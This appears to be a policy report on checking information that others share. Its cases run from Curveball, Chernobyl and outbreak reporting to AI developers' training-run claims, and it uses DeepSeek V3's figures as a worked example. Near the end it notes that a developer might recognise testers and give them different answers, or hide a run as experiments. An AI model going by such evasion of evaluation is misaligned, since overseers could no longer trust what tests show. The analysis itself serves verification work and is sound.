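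The Americans trusted Curveball's story because of its quality and their alliance with Germany. Germany largely deserved that trust, since it did not want to mislead Washington and passed on doubts. Curveball himself was not trustworthy, and his own interest was in getting asylum. A recipient needs to ask both whether its ally is honest and how the ally knows what it reports. The Americans could not answer the second question because they were barred from questioning Curveball.

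### Warnings about Ukraine

Allies still remembered Iraq in November 2021, when American officials began to warn them that Russia might be preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Britain largely agreed, but France and Germany were doubtful. The governments could all see the troops in satellite pictures, but they disagreed about what President Putin meant to do with them. To protect its sources, the United States withheld some of its evidence about his plans.

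Thierry Burkhard, who commanded France's armed forces, told the newspaper Le Monde in March 2022 that the Americans had been right that Russia would invade Ukraine. French intelligence had expected a conquest to do Russia so much harm that it would choose another option. It was right about the harm, but the prospect did not stop Putin. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave overland.

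The allies who doubted the warning shared America's interest in its being accurate, so their doubts came mainly from America's record and from their own reading of Russia. That record was a poor guide this time because Russia's army was in plain view, whereas the American claims about Iraq's weapons, which were never found, had relied heavily on a man the Americans could not question.

Washington also released much of its intelligence publicly, which made the warning more credible because the government risked embarrassment if no attack came. But if the warning had persuaded Russia to call off the invasion, it would have looked like a false alarm. The warning deserved more trust than it got, though other American judgements were less reliable, and many officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

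### The cryptography briefing of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*, an article for The Record, that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive American networks, separately urged the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods.

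Some readers thought the two messages contradicted each other. Steve Povolny, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, said that they addressed different questions, because an attacker can store encrypted messages today and read them years later. Because both statements were public, operators might have delayed if the agencies had played down the danger to calm the public, and the public might have panicked if the agencies had exaggerated it to hurry the operators. In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, each audience gave the agencies a reason not to mislead the other.

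Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Secrecy matters more here than in most intelligence briefings because anyone who learned the methods might be able to use them.

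Britain had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and "valid". He would not identify the encryption affected. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, also for The Record, adds that Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the NSA.

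The meaning of "valid" depends on what the Americans sent. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, whose mathematicians are well placed to examine such a discovery. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), written about earlier findings, explains that anyone who receives the code for a complete, fast attack can run it and see whether it works. Subtler results often need experts, even when a computer has checked the proof, because someone still has to decide whether the proof establishes the right thing. If GCHQ received the method, it could have tested the discovery without relying on American honesty. If it received only a summary, "valid" would mean little more than that Britain trusts the NSA. The public accounts do not show which it received.

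The agency could use its own knowledge of British networks to test some related claims, such as Whitehouse's figure that newer encryption already protects about 70% of the country's internet traffic. The claim that there is no immediate threat is much harder to test, because it depends partly on whether a hostile state has secretly made the same discovery, and having the method would not reveal that. A government spokeswoman said that the NCSC "agrees with the US assertion" on this point, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

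Atlantico's *Cryptopocalypse made in IA* (2026) argues that the warning advertises America's lead over China and helps large American companies sell new security systems. But Anthropic and OpenAI say they are moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. That expense would be hard to justify if the warning were false, though customers will have to take the companies' word about the move until it is finished.

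Britain also risked little by believing the Americans. The NCSC had already told organisations to finish the most urgent changes by the start of 2031, and it kept that deadline. If the discovery turned out to be less serious, organisations would only have done work they needed to do anyway. Suppose ignoring a real weakness does 20 times as much harm as a needless rush. A government should act once it thinks the chance of a real weakness is above 1/21, or about 5%. If acting on a false claim does as much harm as ignoring a true one, the chance must be above 50%. Going to war on an ally's word should require far better evidence than updating software.

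### One source, several governments

Other allies soon issued their own advice. Germany's cybersecurity agency cited recent publications by AI companies and American security agencies as its reason, according to Deutschlandfunk's *BSI und US-Behörden raten wegen KI zu besserer Verschlüsselung* (2026). Its wording was more cautious than Britain's. Arab News' *Germany’s cybersecurity agency urges AI-proof encryption upgrades* quotes the agency as seeing no immediate, widespread threat "based on available information". KultureGeek's *Chiffrement et intelligence artificielle* reports that France's agency examined four papers that Anthropic had published on a different subject.

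Only Britain had said that the discovery was valid, and Britain had learned of it from the United States. Germany was responding to public warnings, and France was assessing other research. But a newspaper reader could easily have concluded that four governments had confirmed the discovery.

Bayes' rule shows how misleading such a count can be. Suppose a recipient initially gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and an agency with its own evidence is four times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false.

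| Agencies reporting the claim | Estimate if each has its own evidence | Estimate if all repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 3 | 96% | 63% |

An agency that does some checking before repeating a claim adds a little evidence that the claim is true. If the second and third agencies always repeat a true claim but reject one false claim in five, the estimated probability that the claim is true is about 73% after all three have reported it. The same reasoning applies to Curveball's hundred or so reports, which all depended on one man's honesty.

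The third-party rule can hide the duplication, since an ally may not be free to say where its information came from. Senders could often help by stating how many original sources a report has, which usually reveals less than naming them. Anthropic and OpenAI say they made their discoveries separately. If both found the same weakness, that would be real corroboration, but they have not said whether their discoveries overlap.

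Anthropic's papers were checked more openly. The company sent drafts to outside cryptographers as well as the US government. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that a group of more than 20 cryptographers then published its own assessment, which found that the main result fell far short of breaking current standards. France's agency adopted that conclusion, and anyone who doubts it can read the published papers. Anthropic could be open because the results posed no practical danger. Some critics still complained that weeks of secrecy had caused needless alarm.

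### An international body that can keep secrets

Allies can brief each other privately, but a larger coalition may also need evidence that an ally is unwilling to publish. Carnegie and Carson describe a disclosure dilemma, in which revealing information would help enforce a rule but also let others adapt in harmful ways. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the evidence would help other countries act, but did not share it.

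Carnegie and Carson argue that removing the sensitive details is a poor solution, because those details are often what would convince a sceptic. They propose instead that states show their evidence to a small staff within an international organisation, bound by strict secrecy rules. The organisation could then use the evidence without releasing it widely. This reverses the usual advice that such bodies should spread information as widely as possible.

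Before the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to the suspected waste sites in North Korea, its governing board saw American satellite pictures of them in a closed session. The agency also had its own dust samples, so it did not have to rely on the pictures alone. An international body without its own evidence can end up repeating a single source's claims, and its reputation for neutrality makes those claims more persuasive.

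Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that states still decide which intelligence to share. A country with many satellites can submit evidence against its rivals and withhold evidence against its friends, and the organisation's staff won't know what it has withheld. The countries with the best intelligence therefore gain influence over which violations the organisation pursues.

The argument also applies to information about a state's own conduct. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of breaking trade rules by subsidising its aircraft industry. Canada withheld much of the information that could have helped to clear it, even though this made it look guiltier. A member of an AI coalition could face the same choice if the records showing that it had kept to the ceiling on training runs also revealed its companies' trade secrets. It might show those records to a trusted secretariat even if it would never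 show them to its rivals. That would remove an honest member's best reason for refusing, although the secretariat would still have to check whether the records were complete.

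## Warnings of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

A government downwind of a burning reactor has only hours to respond and must act before anyone can prove what has happened, whereas a secretariat can take weeks to examine a member's records of its training runs. As with the encryption warning, acting on a false alarm usually does little harm, perhaps keeping cows indoors for a few days. Unlike a member that falsely declares its compliance, a government gains little by inventing an accident at its own power station, so the greater danger is that it fails to report a real one.

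### From the explosion at Chernobyl to the announcement

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at about 1:30 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The first official report to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, was badly wrong. According to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the energy ministry reported that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m. and that nobody needed to leave the nearby city of Pripyat. Soviet leaders soon learned that the accident was much worse and decided to evacuate Pripyat, but they did not warn other countries.

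Radiation at some Swedish measuring stations began to rise on Sunday. On Monday morning, monitors at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear plant sounded an alarm as employees who had walked across open ground were leaving. Managers could not find a leak, but they sent about 800 people away as a precaution, according to the Kyiv Post.

The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes the next few hours. The institute heard from Forsmark at about 10 a.m. and soon learned of raised readings elsewhere in Sweden, in Finland and in Denmark. Sweden's defence research institute, which ran sensitive air filters to detect nuclear weapons tests, became involved at 12:15. Its scientists examined the latest filter from Stockholm and could tell from the proportions of radioactive substances that a reactor had had an accident. Wind data showed that the air had come from the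 western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. they had ruled out every Swedish reactor and listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything was wrong, according to Time magazine. At 9 p.m. in Moscow, almost 68 hours after the explosion, a television newsreader read a four-sentence statement that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. The statement did not give the time of the accident, the amount of radiation or the direction of the cloud, so the Swedes learned little from it that they had not already worked out.

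The Politburo had met that day. In the National Security Archive's translation of the record, *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov says the cloud reached Vilnius the day before. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wants a quick statement, and Anatoly Dobrynin remarks that the Americans will notice the explosion anyway. Nobody mentions Sweden, so the Swedish discovery may not have caused the announcement. But Dobrynin's remark suggests the leaders saw less point in silence because they expected others to find out.

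The delay was most dangerous inside the Soviet Union. Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so advice about contaminated milk is most useful soon after a release. About 1.5 million people, including 160,000 children under seven, lived in the area with the heaviest iodine contamination. In Sweden, farmers kept cows indoors where contamination exceeded the limits, and iodine levels in dairy milk stayed well below the maximum.

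The secrecy also made true statements harder to believe. American intelligence analysts called the Soviet figure of two deaths "preposterous", although two people had in fact died on the first day.

### What the 1986 convention requires

Five months after the accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It took effect on 27 October 1986, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The table summarises the convention's duties and where it leaves room for judgement, based on the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

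| What a state must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|
| Notify the IAEA and affected states "forthwith" of a release that could matter for another state's radiological safety | Whether the release is serious enough, since the text gives no numerical threshold |
| Report the time, place and nature of the accident, then details such as its cause, weather conditions and measurements | Which details to provide in confidence |
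| Answer affected states' questions promptly | How far a prompt answer is "reasonably practicable" |
| Cover accidents at reactors, fuel plants and waste sites, and in transport | Whether to report other accidents, such as one involving a nuclear weapon |

A state has to provide only the information it has at the time, so it can't use an unfinished investigation as an excuse for delay. But the convention does not provide for inspections or penalties. States can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

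An unexplained release in 2017 exposed these limits. Measuring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance. Russia's weather service reported that a station near the Mayak nuclear facility in the Urals had measured 986 times the usual background level. The next day Russia denied any incident at its nuclear facilities (*Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution*, 2017). The IAEA asked its members for information, but none admitted to an accident or to knowing the source. Russian officials later suggested that a satellite's battery had burned up in the atmosphere.

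After an international commission studied the release, the European regulators' group, ENSREG, still had unanswered technical questions. It regretted that the commission had reached no joint conclusion and stood by its own analysis of where the release had probably started. Outside measurements revealed the release but could not force anyone to accept responsibility. Russian officials said the concentrations posed little threat. If so, even a government that knew it was the source could have argued that the convention did not require a warning.

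### Confidential reviews among nuclear operators

Nuclear operators also try to warn each other about faults before they cause accidents. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), to which every commercial operator belongs. It sends engineers from other members' plants to observe a plant and compare its operation with industry standards. The visitors agree on which problems matter and report them to the plant's manager.

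*Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) explains that these reviews take place at the plant's request and that the results stay confidential, which can make people more open. The IAEA runs similar reviews, but their results often become public, which tends to produce "a quite diplomatic report". Publication also doesn't guarantee that countries will follow the advice. IAEA officials told auditors at the US GAO that the agency did not systematically track whether countries followed the advice from its peer reviews.

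It is hard to tell how much WANO's reviews have improved safety. The rate of nuclear incidents fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl, according to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012). But *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds that the rate had been falling since the 1970s, before WANO existed, and regulators and engineers were making their own improvements. The 2012 analysis also found no significant change in the pattern of the most severe losses, so operators had become better at preventing incidents but not noticeably better at stopping them from getting worse.

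In August 2011, five months after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, WANO's managing director reported in *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011) that performance had improved over 20 years but had levelled off in the last five. WANO had reviewed every nuclear station at least once, but 21 stations were not meeting its goal of a review every six years. About 30 reactors sent in no event reports, and reviewers kept finding the same faults. Of the most important events in 2010, 62% were directly related to experience that operators had already shared.

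Fukushima was an extreme example of a lesson that did not lead to action. After floodwater entered the Blayais nuclear plant in France in 1999, European countries strengthened their plants against extreme natural events. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American research institute, found that Japanese operators knew about the Blayais flood and that Fukushima's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), "could and should have upgraded" the plant.

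WANO's members approved reforms in October 2011 that included more frequent reviews and checks on emergency preparedness, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. WANO's *Peer review* describes a move to reviews every four years, with a follow-up after two. WANO now also gives each plant a confidential numerical rating, according to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). These changes address the faults Felgate listed, but outsiders can't use the confidential ratings to judge whether the reforms worked.

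### The International Health Regulations step by step

The International Health Regulations, which almost every state has accepted, set the rules for warning the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks. Unlike the nuclear convention, they let the WHO follow up on information that did not come from the government concerned.

National authorities are supposed to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. They consider whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the state must notify WHO. The state must also notify WHO of even a single case of some diseases, including smallpox and SARS.

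The state must then notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union. Because the 24 hours start with the assessment rather than the first patient, a government can delay notification by assessing slowly.

WHO may also use unofficial reports, such as news stories or messages from doctors. Before it acts on one, it must consult the state where the event is reportedly happening and ask for confirmation. The state must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses WHO's offer to collaborate, WHO can share what it knows with other states when the danger justifies it. WHO says it also determines, with advice from outside experts, whether an event is an international emergency. WHO can't enter a country without permission or punish a government for silence.

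Governments proposed more than 300 changes to the rules after COVID-19, and a much smaller set took effect on 19 September 2025. These amendments add a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and arrangements to help countries pay for their health defences. They also create a committee to support compliance, which may advise governments but not punish them. The 24-hour rule is unchanged. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) notes that the amendments do not bind states that rejected them, which include the United States.

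### SARS and the first reports of COVID-19

SARS, a severe lung disease, infected its first known patient in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. The regulations at the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty to report SARS. On 10 February 2003 WHO's Beijing office received an email about a contagious disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people. The email prompted WHO to ask the government, which reported 305 cases and five deaths the next day. The email had apparently exaggerated the deaths, but it was right about the outbreak.

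The official figures were still misleading two months later. In early April the health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases, but Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that one hospital there had 60. On 20 April the government raised the city's total from 37 to 339 and dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor. SARS eventually killed 774 people worldwide.

The new regulations were in force when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019. On 30 December, internal notices from the city's health commission leaked online, and the next day the commission published a bulletin about 27 cases of pneumonia. WHO's office in China found the bulletin on the commission's website. WHO asked for confirmation on 1 January and received information about 44 cases on 3 January. WHO's early public statements suggested that China had reported the outbreak to it, which WHO corrected in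 a fuller timeline in June 2020.

| | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| **How WHO first heard** | An unofficial email, almost three months after the first known case | A city government's public bulletin and news reports, about a month after the first known cases |
| **First national figures for WHO** | One day after WHO asked | Two days after WHO asked |
| **Who first published the virus's genome** | Laboratories in Canada and the United States | A Shanghai laboratory, without official permission |
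| **Who revealed how serious it was** | Doctors in Hanoi and Hong Kong, and Jiang in Beijing | A government expert, who confirmed on 20 January that it spread between people |

WHO heard about COVID-19 sooner, but the new rules don't fully explain this because more people were also online by 2019. WHO did not first learn of either outbreak through a formal notice from the national government. WHO's right to follow up unofficial reports therefore did more for early warning than governments' duty to notify it.

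People inside China also had reasons to keep quiet. On 3 January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. The authorities closed the Shanghai laboratory for "rectification" the day after it published the genome. A warning may have to pass through a hospital, a city, a province and a ministry to reach WHO. If each passes on 80% of the alarming reports it receives, only about 41% reach WHO, even if the national government wants to be open.

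### When a warning brings punishment

South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to WHO on 24 November 2021 and announced it publicly the next day. Within hours, Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions. Dutch scientists later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa's report. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to punishment for being good at detecting variants.

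South Africa kept publishing its findings, so Omicron is evidence that honesty can harm a country, but not that this harm makes governments hide outbreaks. Meningitis in Africa offers better evidence on that. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined reports to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and fewer countries then reported meningitis. After another large outbreak in 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, and reporting rose among countries that had not reported any before.

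The prevalence of the disease also varies, so a fall in reports may reflect fewer outbreaks, more concealment, or both. But the changes in both directions are consistent with governments responding to the consequences they expect from reporting.

Companies can respond in the same way. In 2012 TEPCO admitted that it had played down the tsunami risk at Fukushima. The company described a "latent fear" that it would have to shut the plant until it had improved its defences, according to its report, quoted in Yahoo News' *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012). Admitting the risk would have cost TEPCO money immediately, even if a tsunami never came.

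A simple calculation brings these incentives together. Suppose a government that reports an outbreak loses *S* from travel and trade bans but receives help worth *H*. If it hides the outbreak, there is a chance *q* that others find out, in which case it loses *S* plus a further penalty *R* for the concealment. Reporting pays if

*q* ≥ (*S* − *H*) / (*S* + *R*)

| Loss from bans (*S*) | Help (*H*) | Penalty for hiding (*R*) | Chance of discovery at which reporting pays |
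|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 40% |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 33% |

The figures are invented, and they leave out the harm that a hidden outbreak does to a government's own people, which is another reason to report. With smaller bans or more help, reporting becomes the better choice even when a hidden outbreak is much less likely to be discovered. A heavier penalty for hiding has the same effect, but it can also discourage reporting by a government that has been silent for a few days. If a late confession brings the same penalty as being caught, the government may prefer to stay silent and hope that nobody finds out.

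### Protecting reports without protecting negligence

Confidentiality can reduce the harm a government risks by warning early. Under the health regulations, WHO generally may not release what a government tells it unless, for example, it has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally. Governments can therefore report doubtful cases more safely, but other countries may have less time to respond. The regulations also discourage needless bans. Countries are supposed to choose restrictions no harsher than the danger requires and to explain the serious ones to WHO, though nobody can fine a country that ignores these rules. Help is easier to deliver than protection from bans, because a fund or a vaccine supplier can promise help without controlling what every other government does.

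Other fields have borrowed these ideas. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) proposes an anonymous database and blame-free reporting for particle-beam cancer treatment. It cites the alerts that American nuclear plants receive from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

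Critics can point out that an operator may use the same protections to hide negligence. INPO's experience with Peach Bottom, a nuclear station in Pennsylvania, supports them. The station's owner, Philadelphia Electric, later sent INPO's confidential account of the case to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with a covering letter by Austin (1988). In December 1984 INPO told the company's top executives that performance was declining. A year later it gave the station its lowest rating and called standards "unacceptably low", but the managers were defensive. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the station to shut down after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift. One person interviewed afterwards described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

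INPO had found serious problems more than two years before the shutdown, but it had no legal power to make the company fix them, and the public could not read its reports. The regulator had also criticised the station's management in June 1986, so secrecy was not the only reason for the delay.

Defenders of the system can point to Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which describes self-regulation in the American nuclear industry after Three Mile Island as a surprising success. James Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), attributes this success partly to confidentiality, but also to numerical grades, pressure from other companies and effects on insurance rates. An operator can therefore speak openly to INPO's reviewers and still face consequences for a bad result.

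Confidential warnings can also replace public ones. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found about 12 cases in two years in which the regulator had not issued a public safety notice because INPO had already told the industry privately. It recommended that the regulator publish such notices anyway. American operators must also report significant events directly to the regulator, and those reports are public. Operators can therefore discuss the causes of a fault in confidence, but they must still tell the regulator about the event itself.

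## What an AI developer's account of a training run can establish

A training run releases nothing that monitors in another country can detect, unlike a reactor fire, whose radiation can set off alarms abroad. Other members of a coalition therefore usually learn about a run from the developer or its government. Suppose a developer tells them that it has started a run of a certain size on certain data, that it has no other large run under way, and that the model will pass agreed tests and have agreed safeguards. Outsiders can test some of these claims fairly well and others hardly at all, so they need to consider each one separately.

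### Whether a run exists and how large it is

A developer has little reason to invent a run, except perhaps to impress investors or worry a rival. The largest runs also need equipment that is hard to hide. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic speed for Nvidia's H100, a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 290,000 chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Satellites can photograph the buildings and any gas turbines beside them, and chip makers and power companies have their own sales records.

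This physical evidence shows what a site could do, but not what it is doing. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training, because it is too big to be the best way of serving users. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and think that finding a data centre falls far short of showing how its owner uses it. The evidence is also weaker for smaller runs, because a cluster of 2,000 chips draws about 3 megawatts and can share a building with a lot of ordinary computing.

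Recipients can estimate a run's size from the model itself. For a language model, the number of operations is roughly

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) that are active at any one time, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. If the developer also states how many chips it used and for how long, recipients can calculate the size a second way and compare the results.

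### DeepSeek's figures for V3

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with an unusually detailed technical report. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under American export rules. That is about 10 billion chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second, or about a third of the H800's nominal peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 with 16-bit numbers. This is plausible, because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. If the result had been 150% of the peak, at least one of the figures would almost certainly have been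 wrong.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours. The original report gave 2.664 million for the main stage of training and attributed the rest of its total to later stages. The later paper puts the chips' speed at 39% to 44% of the peak, which is higher than the simple formula gives, mainly because the paper also counts operations that the formula leaves out.

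Outside analysts disagreed less about the run than the headlines suggested. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs. It estimated that the chips ran at only 23% of their peak speed. However, it measured this against the higher peak for 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the training, and it assumed a slower type of H800 than the one DeepSeek later described. Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures because Meta's Llama 3 70B had taken about twice as much computation and performed much worse. Epoch AI attributed the difference to DeepSeek-V3's better design.

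The consistency of the figures is limited evidence that they are true. Outsiders could count V3's parameters because DeepSeek had released the model, but the numbers of tokens and chip-hours both came from DeepSeek. If the company had used twice as many of each as it reported, the calculation would still have given one third of the peak. This kind of check can expose false figures only if they are inconsistent, though a more detailed report gives a developer who lies more figures to keep consistent.

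The chip-hours figure later appeared in a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), an American congressional committee that studies competition with China's ruling party. The committee had found the figure in Nvidia's internal records. Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, so they may have known the number first-hand. But the sentence in the records matches one in DeepSeek's own report word for word, so Nvidia may have copied it. As with the encryption warnings, the second document may not be independent evidence.

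DeepSeek priced the chip-hours at $2 each, for a total of about $5.6 million. It stated in its report that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took the figure for the cost of developing the model. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared this to mistaking the price of one part for the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total. Both figures could be right, since the larger one covers the equipment for a whole research programme rather than a single run.

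### Data and methods

A finished model reveals little about what its developer trained it on. After DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, OpenAI's researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees of a journal paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). But DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's web data would have included AI-generated text.

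Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a fuller statement in which DeepSeek says it trained the base model only on web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. This explanation is hard to test from outside, because a model that picked up such answers by accident may behave much like one whose developer supplied them on purpose. An investigator would need the data or the records of how DeepSeek collected it. Stanford CRFM, which scores developers on what they disclose, gave DeepSeek no points for disclosure of its main public datasets, web crawler or licensed sources.

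Claims about methods are much easier to test. Other developers can try a published technique on a small model and see whether it saves computation. DeepSeek itself tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before training V3. It has also published some of the software it used. A rival can therefore confirm that the techniques work without knowing whether DeepSeek described everything it did.

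### Test results and safeguards

Anyone who can download a model can repeat its developer's tests and add new ones. The congressional letter describes how the security company CrowdStrike ran R1 on its own computers. CrowdStrike found R1 comparable to Western models at writing code, which supported DeepSeek's account of the model's abilities. For reasons CrowdStrike could not determine, R1 also became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese government probably considers sensitive.

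Without such access, outsiders depend on the results the developer chooses to report. Patel and colleagues complain that DeepSeek's paper on R1 left out benchmarks on which the model did not lead. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer that offers access only through a website might recognise testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them different answers from other users. They add that tests of a public product can't show what the developer does with models it has not released.

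Outsiders can test a public model's safeguards by trying to get around them. One success shows that the safeguards can fail, but if every attempt fails, a more skilled attacker may still succeed. Outsiders can examine almost nothing about the safeguards inside the company, such as protection against theft of the model.

Belfield suggests that, before training, developers state which internal and external teams will test the model, what support those teams will have and how many weeks they will get. Once the tests are over, others can compare this plan with what happened. An outside team would know whether it got the promised six weeks or only two, so the developer would no longer be the only source of that information.

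### Whether another large run is under way

The last claim in the briefing is the hardest to test, since even a complete and accurate account of one run can't show whether there were others. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s, all shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created the company. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of the H800s. It could have used the other H800s for almost four more runs of the same size in the same 54 days, and every figure in the V3 report would still have been correct.

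*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that policy and regulatory constraints limited the network used for V3 to just over 2,000 chips, although its design allowed for 16,384. But this statement covers only one network, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek's chips were spread over several places.

There is no sign that DeepSeek carried out such hidden runs, and it had plenty of ordinary uses for its other chips. Epoch AI found that final training runs for released models accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. These are shares of spending, and the shares of computing operations could differ. Still, even an honest developer does most of its research computing outside the runs it announces, so a dishonest one could pass off a hidden run as a series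 of experiments.

In September 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them in early experiments, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. Its earlier description of V3's final run could be accurate without mentioning them. DeepSeek also put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million, and had warned that its estimate relied on a guess about how many questions and answers each training step used. Outside estimates can be several times too high or too low when the developer leaves out a number like this.

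A later dispute concerned which chips DeepSeek was using. In February 2026 a senior American official said that the company had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, possibly in violation of export controls. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of this before releasing the model, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Virginia Business reported that the official also expected the company to claim it had used Huawei's chips. When DeepSeek released V4 that spring, it did not disclose what hardware it had used for training, according to Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here*. The American government had not published its evidence, so other countries had only the official's word. Examining the released model would not have helped them if a developer can remove such signs, as the official expected DeepSeek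 to do.

### What to share, with whom and when

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their models, including before and during training as appropriate. They also promised to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details that they couldn't publish. Belfield sets out what a company could share before a run begins:

- when it expects to start and finish
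- how much computation it expects to use
- what kinds of data it will use
- how capable and how dangerous it expects the model to be
- how it will watch for surprises during training
- where the computers are, who owns them and what powers them
- how it will protect the run from theft and sabotage
- who will test the model, and with what time and support

A company planning a run should already have all of this information, so reporting it would cost little compared with the run. Early notice would give testers time to prepare and would help security agencies protect the data centre. Belfield would make some items public and share others only with governments. For example, a company might announce that its security meets its commitments but tell only its government how it protects the model.

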